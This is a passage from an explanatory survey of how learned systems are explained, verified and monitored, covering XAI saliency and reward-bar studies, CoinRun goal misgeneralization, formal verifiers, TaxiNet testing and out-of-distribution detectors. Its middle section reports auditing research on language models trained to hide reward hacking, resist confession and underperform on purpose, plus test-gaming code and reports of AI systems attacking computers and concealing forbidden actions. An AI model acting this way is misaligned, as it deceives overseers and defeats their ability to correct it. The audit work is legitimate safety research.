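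These tests used only one type of agent, which had no memory, unlike the agents in the hint experiment. But the faults appeared with more than one kind of saliency map, including the blurring kind. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those by experiment, which is roughly what happened with the Ms. Pac-Man agent.

The paper credits a US Air Force contract and mentions neither DARPA nor XAI. Its senior author, David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts, did have DARPA funding for work on explanation, through a four-year award as a subcontractor to Charles River Analytics (Heney, 2017, *UMass Amherst scientist receives $1.4 million to advance AI*). Neither source connects that award to the Air Force contract, so the test can't count as a result of the program.

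Jensen told Heney that researchers needed to understand the inside of a network partly because "sometimes a system finds a really crazy way to reach its goal". He worried about strange methods and unexpected failures, and seems to have taken the goal itself as given.

### The labels on the reward bars

Reward decomposition comes closer than a saliency map to describing an objective, because it shows what an agent expects to gain from each action. But it groups all of those expected gains under labels the designer chose in advance, so it doesn't show an undeclared aim separately.

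Suppose the designers of the drone that heads for bright patches split its reward into delivery, damage and fuel, as in the earlier example. Over a town, the drone must choose between a bright tin roof and a shaded pad.

| Reward type | Land on roof | Land on pad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +9 | +2 | +7 |
| Damage | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fuel | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 7 | −1 | +8 |

According to this explanation, the drone chose the roof mainly to make the delivery. The explanation is faithful in that it shows the numbers the drone compared, but the word "delivery" is misleading. The network learned to predict the delivery reward from whatever accompanied it in training, and brightness, which the table doesn't mention, predicted it perfectly.

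An operator who knew that the bright patch was a roof would see that +9 for delivery made no sense. The reward bars could therefore warn the operator before the drone landed, but only if someone checked them while the drone was over the town. They would have looked normal in the training scenes. People may also miss a visible anomaly, since few of those who saw reward bars in Oregon State's tank experiment mentioned the agent's mistaken penalties.

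### The coin at the end of the level

The drone is hypothetical, but researchers have observed the same problem in CoinRun, the game with many generated levels that the Charles River team also used. An agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on standard levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles well, so the change hadn't simply confused it. The specified objective was to get the coin, but the agent's behavior was better described as trying to reach the end.

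Success rates alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a proposed remedy, found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because an agent crossing a level often bumps into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that would ignore it completely. The coin may therefore have had some influence, but clearly much less than the designers intended.

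In 2020, before this result, Hilton and colleagues' *Understanding RL Vision* studied a CoinRun agent with much better tools than a saliency map. From each screen, the agent's network produces a policy and an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level. The researchers grouped the activity of a hidden layer into features that matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate.

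The coin feature raised the network's estimate. At one point the network misidentified a curved, yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for one step.

Hilton and colleagues also checked their analysis by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20 percent of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited network evidently still had other ways of detecting them. Still, this is strong evidence that the features affected the agent's behavior, and more than most saliency studies provide.

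The agent turned out not to be after the coin, though readers could naturally conclude from this analysis that it was. When Langosco's group put the same published network into levels with the coin moved, it also ran past the coin unless it happened to hit it. Hilton and colleagues had not set out to show that the agent was after the coin.

The attribution was not at fault. In the training levels, a coin on the screen meant that the end of the level was near, so it was a sign of likely success whether the agent wanted the coin or the end. The agent also doesn't use its estimate of success to choose actions, so a feature can raise the estimate without attracting the agent. Both points limit what anyone can conclude from even a faithful explanation of this kind.

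Langosco's group then applied the same tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and in one playthrough the estimate rose far more when the far right wall came into view. Part of the change may have occurred because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game. Still, the tools seemed to point to the right answer once someone had separated the coin from the end of the level, but by then the agent had already shown its objective by running past the coin.

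*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the CoinRun result, reports that varying the coin's position in training fixed the problem. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The fix is easy here because a person can see in advance that "get the coin" and "reach the end" are different goals. The designers of an autonomous vehicle would have to guess which of the many things that occurred together in training might occur separately later.

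### Planted faults

A fairer test of an explanation method is to plant a fault in a network and ask someone else to find it. Casper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using a benchmark of 12 trojans of three types. A trojan is a planted fault that makes the network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in an image.

Researchers tested whether 16 attribution and saliency methods would highlight a trojan's trigger. The methods struggled even when given images that contained it. That is a bad sign, because someone looking for an unknown fault probably won't have such an image. The pixels in the hint experiment were on every screen, so any saliency map could mark them, but a trojan's trigger may not appear until an attacker uses it.

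Seven feature synthesis methods did better. They generate new images that strongly activate parts of the network, so they can produce a picture of a trigger that nobody has supplied. Casper and colleagues still found much room for improvement.

XAI did some work on faults of this kind. The program's retrospective lists an interactive debugger for inspecting poisoned training data. Its developers applied it to a dataset from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Such a tool is useful if an attacker planted the fault in data that someone can still examine, but it would be less useful for CoinRun, where the data contained nothing suspicious.

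### Audits for hidden objectives

Later researchers took on a task that XAI had left out, discovering a system's objectives. They mostly study large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group tries to discover it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers) and to conceal this objective. They gave the model to four teams who had not been told what was hidden, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 exercise, investigators who could only send messages to the models and read the replies failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

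Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviors in four models, combining two ways of teaching the behavior (from example conversations or from invented documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

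The investigator chats with a model, may use one additional tool, and finally writes down ten guesses. It succeeds if any of the ten is right, which is a fairly generous standard. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool. These are some of the average results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
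| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write in an unusual format, while a second AI system supplies many different prompts. In one case, the hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, whereas ordinary chat had rarely revealed it.

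Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped less than might be expected. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. Still, they were sometimes very useful. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator noticed this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a tool that breaks the network's activity into interpretable features and in 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words. It succeeded in 15 runs when it used a helper model to force the start of the replies, which doesn't require access to the network's internal activity.

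The right evidence was often not enough to identify a hidden behavior. One such behavior was writing programs that pass tests by listing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The feature tool pointed to programming competitions, a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. People in the Oregon State experiments had similar trouble when they had no review procedure.

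Success in these games is encouraging but doesn't show that auditors could find an objective that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that make a behavior easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Some of the behaviors they trained, such as flattering the user, are habits rather than objectives. On the hardest models, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was only 22.2 percent, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

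### Reading a network's activity as text

Some newer tools translate a network's internal activity directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes it in words. The second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from those words alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

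This is a considerable improvement on the Berkeley team's written justifications, which only had to resemble human ones. The second copy can reconstruct the network's state only if the description carries information about it. But a reader may still understand the words differently from how the second copy uses them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

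A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere. On a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, AI investigators with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

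Other tools look for individual concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They report that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Unlike network dissection, CAMEL and reward bars, tools of this kind don't require a designer to name the relevant concepts in advance, which is an advantage when looking for an aim that nobody declared.

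### What XAI did not have

The audits had better tools than XAI, and they also tested something different. The audit researchers knew what objective they had hidden, so they could score an investigator on whether it found that objective. XAI used its five measures to score explanations on whether they helped users. The program's closest equivalent to an auditing game was its work on "poisoned" StarCraft II agents, but the same team planted the rules and built the explanations.

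The models in the audits had also learned to resist questioning. An explanation method that works on a cooperative system, or on one that does not detect that it is being examined, may fail on a system trained to conceal something. None of the XAI experiments described here included an agent trained to mislead the person reading its explanation.

The auditors also had more freedom to spend a long time on one model, invent situations for it and follow up anything odd. DARPA's operator had a mission to run and was supposed to get what he needed from the explanation provided. The CoinRun case suggests that finding a hidden objective is much more like conducting an investigation than reading a display, and it would probably have been unreasonable to expect most operators to do it.

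The program's leaders did not consider such systems a pressing concern. The retrospective recalls the speculation about superintelligence in 2015, when DARPA was planning XAI, and concludes that by 2021 the AI apocalypse had become "a distant curiosity". That view was defensible for agents that played Atari games by rote, but it is much harder to defend now.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave very different reasons for Anthropic's current work on explaining networks. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less than it used to.

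Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favors work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change a year earlier at Google DeepMind, whose team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic already builds monitors for deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

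## Proving and testing a learned component before use

Assured Autonomy did not require anyone to understand why a network acts as it does. To check that a network never steers too sharply, an engineer can calculate the largest steering command it could give. This is a form of formal verification, a proof that covers every input in a stated range. The engineer can instead search a simulator for a situation in which the network does steer too sharply. This is falsification, which can find faults but can't show that there are none.

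### Bounding a network's output

A single unit might compute ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x₁ lies between 1 and 2, and x₂ between 0 and 0.25, then x₁ − 2x₂ is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.25, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. It is largest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, which gives 2. Neither number is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies between 0.5 and 2. If the steering command is half the output, it lies between 0.25 and 1. This calculation proves the bounds for every input in these ranges, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

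*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, a verifier has to show that

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X

In the example, X is the pair of input ranges, and S might be every steering command above 1.2.

The same arithmetic works layer by layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. For example, a second unit, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an output between 0.75 and 2. If the next layer subtracts the first unit's output, h₁, from h₂, the ranges alone allow results from 0.75 − 2 = −1.25 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. But both units are always positive here, so the result is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − 2x₂) = x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.25. The calculated range is eleven times as wide as the true one because it pairs the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, and no single input produces both.

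Each further layer widens ranges that are already too wide. After enough layers, the calculated range may include unsafe values that the network never produces, so the proof fails even though the network is safe.

Verifiers can avoid much of this looseness by passing formulas instead of numbers from layer to layer, so that x₁ cancels as it did above. This is harder for a unit whose sum could be positive or negative, because ReLU follows a different formula on each side of zero. A verifier can bound such a unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if the sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. These bounds are fast to compute, but they bring back some of the looseness.

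### Splitting the problem into cases

Marabou, an open-source solver, removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. It turns the network into a list of constraints. The weights become linear equations, and each ReLU becomes a choice between "the output equals the sum" and "the output is zero". Marabou then adds the opposite of the property the engineer wants, for example that the output exceeds 0.3. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property holds for every input. Any values that do satisfy them give a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

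Suppose x₁ in the example can now be anything from 0 to 2. Either unit might be off, meaning that its sum is zero or less, and the ranges alone allow h₂ − h₁ to lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Splitting gives four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Result of h₂ − h₁ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₂ | 0 to 0.25 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂, with x₁ at most 2x₂ | 0 to 0.25 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | Impossible, since x₂ would be negative | None |

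The result therefore never exceeds 0.25, and the property holds.

The number of cases doubles with every unit that could be on or off. A standard test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

In practice a solver can skip most of the cases. A unit that stays on throughout the input range needs no split, and the solver can drop a group of cases once a quick bound shows that they are all safe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyzed a driving controller with 500 units and found that only seven could switch at the start of the analysis.

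Solvers of this kind can also find faults that have little to do with any single output. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that researchers used Marabou to detect infinite loops in a real robot's navigation.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, follows a set of inputs through the network. It represents the set as a star, a shape defined by a center, some directions and linear limits on how far the shape extends along them. Multiplying a star by a layer's weights produces another star, with no approximation. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, NNV can split the star in two and follow both pieces, which is exact but slow. It can instead replace the pieces with one larger star, which is fast but can include values the network cannot produce.

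The exact mode is both sound (it never proves a false property) and complete (it eventually settles every question). The faster mode is only sound, so a failed proof may mean only that the bound was too loose. *NNV* (2020) reports tests of the tool on the ACAS Xu networks and on a learned cruise control. Vanderbilt had an Assured Autonomy contract, but that alone doesn't show the program paid for NNV.

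### The network and the vehicle together

A proof that a steering command stays between 0.25 and 1 doesn't show that the car stays on the road, because each command moves the car, which changes the sensor readings the network uses to choose the next command. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. To verify it, a tool has to calculate every position the car could reach after one step, use those positions to bound the network's next inputs, and repeat.

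When a tool computes bounds for a control loop, its overestimates can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 meter of a line and steers halfway back to it at every step. After ten steps it is within a millimeter of the line. A tool that bounds the position and the correction separately has to allow for a car that is 1 meter to the right and moves another half meter to the right. Its bound grows by half at every step and reaches 58 meters after ten. To prove anything useful, the tool has to track how the correction depends on the position.

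Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, does this by describing the network in the same mathematical terms as the vehicle. Engineers often model a vehicle as a hybrid system, in which some quantities change smoothly according to differential equations and the equations themselves can switch at certain moments. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, showed that a network can take this form too if its units use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. Their method relies on the equation

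g′(t) = x · g(t) · (1 − g(t)), with g(0) = 0.5

whose solution at time t = 1 is exactly σ(x). For x = 2, g starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.88 after one unit of time. Each layer of the network becomes one stage of such motion. Verisig joins these stages to the vehicle's own equations and passes the whole system to an existing tool for hybrid systems.

The team used Verisig to prove that a simulated quadrotor would reach its goal without hitting obstacles. The paper credits a DARPA contract but does not name the program.

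### The racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried Verisig on a harder problem, a model racing car that drives through hallways using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser beams. A network used these distances to steer, while the throttle stayed constant. The researchers wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter range in the middle of the hallway would drive for seven seconds, including a right-angle turn, without coming within 0.3 meters of a wall.

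The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. The car's LiDAR produces 1,081 rays per scan, but most of the networks used only 21. Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. It nearly finished verifying one with 41 rays and could not handle 61 rays.

To keep the bounds tight, the researchers divided the starting range into slices 0.5 or 0.2 centimeters wide and ran each slice separately. Each of the seven proofs took an estimated 42 to 115 hours of computing (the average time per slice multiplied by the number of slices), though many slices could be run at once. The network with 41 rays took more than 320 hours, and two of its 100 slices were still unfinished after a day.

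The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the time was spent on the car and the LiDAR, because a ray pointing near a corner might hit either of two walls and Verisig had to follow each possibility. Some larger networks were quicker to verify than smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that a large network that responds smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

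They then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve networks, first with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives this comparison:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Of the networks with proofs, one completed none of its ten runs in the ordinary hallway and another completed two. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that every ray returns the true distance to a wall. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space. The researchers produced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

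Ivanov and colleagues report that verification correlated strongly with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. Their figures don't support this well, since the networks without proofs drove about as safely under that condition. In the ordinary hallway, the training method mattered much more. The six networks trained with one algorithm, TD3, drove safely in 54 of 60 runs, and the six trained with an older one, DDPG, in 22 of 60. Difficulty in proving safety did give some warning, since the two networks that had proofs but drove badly had both needed the narrowest slices.

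### Why a camera resists specification

The researchers could write down what the racing car's LiDAR should report, because hallway walls are straight and trigonometry gives the length of each ray. Camera images are much harder to specify. An engineer might want to prove that whenever a camera image shows a runway, the network estimates the aircraft's position to within half a meter. The half-meter limit is a simple inequality, but to a verifier, a color image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for which lists are pictures of runways. Such a formula would have to include runways at dawn, in the rain and covered in tire marks but exclude roads, and an engineer who had it would have much less need for a trained network.

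One common substitute is to start from a real photograph and prove that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of its full range. The statement is precise, but it covers only images almost identical to the photograph, and a shadow across the runway changes thousands of pixels by far more than that.

Another substitute is to put a second network that draws images from a few numbers in front of the first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a competition for verifiers that included such a test for a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading and two numbers that stand for everything else about the scene. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems. But such a proof covers only images that the second network can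 draw, which excludes shadows if it never learned to draw them.

Simple requirements can also go wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved, for their own model of the road, that a learned controller would never hit another car in a single lane, however long the trip. But they found that the official specification and simulator for the problem were inconsistent with each other.

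### Searching a simulator for failures

VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a simulator to generate images and applies the requirement to where the aircraft goes, so engineers don't have to define what counts as a picture of a runway. They still have to describe the situations to test, using Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program specifies what can vary, over what range and how often. For example, it might place an aircraft up to 8 meters from the center line and allow rain only with certain types of cloud.

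VerifAI picks a situation from this description, runs the simulation and calculates a score ρ for how well the system met the requirement. If the aircraft has to stay within 1.5 meters of the line, and d(t) is its distance from the line at time t, the score is

ρ = 1.5 − max d(t)

An aircraft that strays at most 1.2 meters scores 0.3, while one that strays 4 meters scores −2.5. The score is more useful than a plain pass or fail because it also shows which of two successful runs came closer to failing. VerifAI can use the score to choose the next situation to test. In one method, cross-entropy sampling, it shifts its choices toward the kinds of situation that scored worst and repeats until most of its tests fail.

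### TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used these tools on TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy. The paper lists the program as one of its funders. TaxiNet's neural network takes images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the center line and how far its heading is off. An ordinary handwritten controller uses the two estimates to steer.

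Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 meters of the center line. Many tests started up to 8 meters away, so for those the researchers required only that the aircraft get within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

The Boeing team gave the Berkeley team the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so that the Berkeley team wouldn't know where to look for gaps. After the first round of experiments, Boeing revealed the details. The Berkeley team then trained its own copy and repeated the experiments, with similar results. The figures below come from the second round.

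The Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds and the rain. The flight simulator X-Plane drew the images and simulated the aircraft's motion. Finding failures was easy, even with situations chosen at random. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent.

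To find out why, the researchers plotted the scores against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 meters along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the crossing hid the center line and edge markings in the images.

The afternoon failures were stranger, because TaxiNet did poorly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway was easy to see, but did better under heavy cloud. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They suspected that the shadow was causing the errors, so they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator. The afternoon swings in performance disappeared. Since nothing else had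 changed, this is good evidence that the shadow was the cause.

They also checked whether the network or the controller was at fault by repeating the failed runs and giving the controller the aircraft's true position and heading. The controller met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's estimates.

The researchers then trained new networks on the same number of images as before, taken from situations that the Scenic program generated. For one network, they used a method that spreads the situations more evenly than random sampling does. For another, they used many more images from the start of the runway and the area around the crossing.

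| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random situations | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread situations | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the start and crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on a wider variety of situations removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but did not fix the errors at the crossing. The version with extra images rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several meters and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding images of known failures could also reduce performance. When the researchers gave a retrained network 20 percent more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent, whereas adding the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85 percent.

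Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 percent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for service. The improvement is also partly due to how they measured it, because the training images and the test runs came from largely the same description of the world. The figures don't measure performance in snow or at night, conditions the program left out.

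Even a perfect score would have been fairly weak evidence. By the rule of thumb given earlier for fatal crashes, 4,000 runs without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300 in situations like those in the simulator. The program's trial on a real aircraft was separate, as were the alarms meant to catch unfamiliar conditions during operation.

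The study's method is most convincing for diagnosing faults. The researchers found a cause that few people would have thought to put in a specification, confirmed it by experiment, and located the faulty part of the system.

### How far verification reaches now

Verifiers have improved greatly since the program began. The 2025 neural network verification competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 verifiers and 24 main sets, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor.

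| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Taxiing aircraft with generated images | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu problems. They originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

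A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, because their calculations can't be split into straight-line pieces as ReLU can. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the organizers accept a claimed proof unless someone produces a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

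Verifiers are software and have bugs. One gave 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, and even the winner gave one. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main competition, though two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers run it with limited precision. The organizers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

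NNV came fifth. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, which can also analyze video and check what happens if a network's weights change slightly. For problems too large for an exact answer, it offers a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Progress on the closed loop has been slower. Akinwande and colleagues tested their new method on 12 standard problems, all with controllers that read a few numbers rather than an image. The method handled ten, more than any of the five older tools they compared it with. It proved six of the eight properties that hold and calculated the reachable positions for four systems whose requirements do not hold. The cruise-control problem took half a second on an ordinary workstation. None of the tools tested could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking in two dimensions.

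Akinwande and colleagues also tested a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped obstacle, again with images generated by a neural network. The car has only two state variables, distance and speed, and an earlier method had divided their possible values into 10,000 combinations. For 3,868 of these, that method could neither prove that the car would stop in time nor find a crash. The team settled some of them without analyzing the braking network, by showing that drag alone would slow the car enough to stop in time even if it never braked. Their experiments on this one system took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

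## Monitoring a system in operation and updating its assurance case

When shiny surfaces misled the racing car's LiDAR, nothing on the car detected that its proofs no longer applied. The run-time half of Assured Autonomy was meant to detect such changes during operation and make the vehicle slow down, stop or switch controllers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A neural network produces an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. Cai and Koutsoukos built a detector for such images as part of Vanderbilt University's Assured Autonomy project (*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe the project in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

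The detector uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares how strange a new input is with how strange familiar inputs are. Engineers first collect a calibration set, which consists of images from the same conditions as the training data that the network did not train on. A scoring function gives each image a number, with higher numbers for stranger images. During operation, the detector scores each new image in the same way and calculates

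p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores, and two of them are at least as high as the new image's score. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If the threshold is 0.05, the detector raises an alarm. The added 1s count the new image itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave them out, which would give 2/99, or about 0.02. The difference is negligible with the 2,040 calibration images they used in their main test.

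The method guarantees a limit on false alarms for any scoring function, even a bad one. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, it is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 are sorted by strangeness. It has a 5 percent chance of being among the five strangest, so the detector will raise a false alarm for about 5 percent of familiar images.

The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, though. A detector that scored every image at random would also have a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but it would be useless. A detector's ability to catch unfamiliar images depends entirely on its scoring function.

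Cai and Koutsoukos tried two neural networks for scoring how unfamiliar an image is. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it from that code. It learns from familiar images and tends to reconstruct others badly, so its reconstruction error serves as the score. The other network, deep support vector data description (SVDD), learns to map familiar images to points close to a fixed center, and the score is the squared distance from that center.

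### From single images to an alarm

A camera that supplies 20 images a second would trigger about one false alarm every second at a threshold of 0.05. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several values of p into a single number that becomes large only if many of them are small:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε · pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

With ε fixed at 0.5, each p contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. The factor is 1 for p = 0.25, about 0.56 for p = 0.81 and 5 for p = 0.01. After ten values of 0.01 in a row, the product of the factors is almost 10 million. With familiar images the factor averages 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The integral averages over every ε between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose a value for ε.

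The SVDD version takes its values of p from the most recent images, typically the last ten. The autoencoder version makes several slightly different reconstructions of the current image and gets a value from each. It then keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

They tested both versions on an emergency brake in a driving simulator. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometers an hour while a network estimated the distance from camera images. The network had been trained with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. In 92 of 200 test episodes the rain rose above 20, which changed only the images, not the tires' grip. In one of these episodes, the network's error grew from the usual half a meter to almost 11 meters, and the car crashed.

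Depending on the settings, the detectors raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 episodes with familiar rain. They missed none of the 92 with heavier rain. The average delay was 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. A car at 95 kilometers an hour travels 16 to 28 meters in that time. The rain increased gradually, by at most half a point per image, so the detectors typically responded to conditions only slightly outside the training range.

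These are good results, but Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm settings by searching for ones with a short delay, and they don't mention using separate episodes for the search. The test was also small. With no false alarms in 108 episodes, the true rate could still be almost 3 percent per episode, or about one false alarm every four minutes if an episode lasts about seven seconds.

The 5 percent guarantee does not directly apply to these combined alarms. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the images are equally probable in any order. Consecutive video images violate this assumption because each one closely resembles the last. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem and argue that the assumption is reasonable over a short window. The autoencoder version has a similar weakness because its values all come from one image. In one episode, a speed limit sign that the autoencoder could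 not reconstruct well made many of these values small at once.

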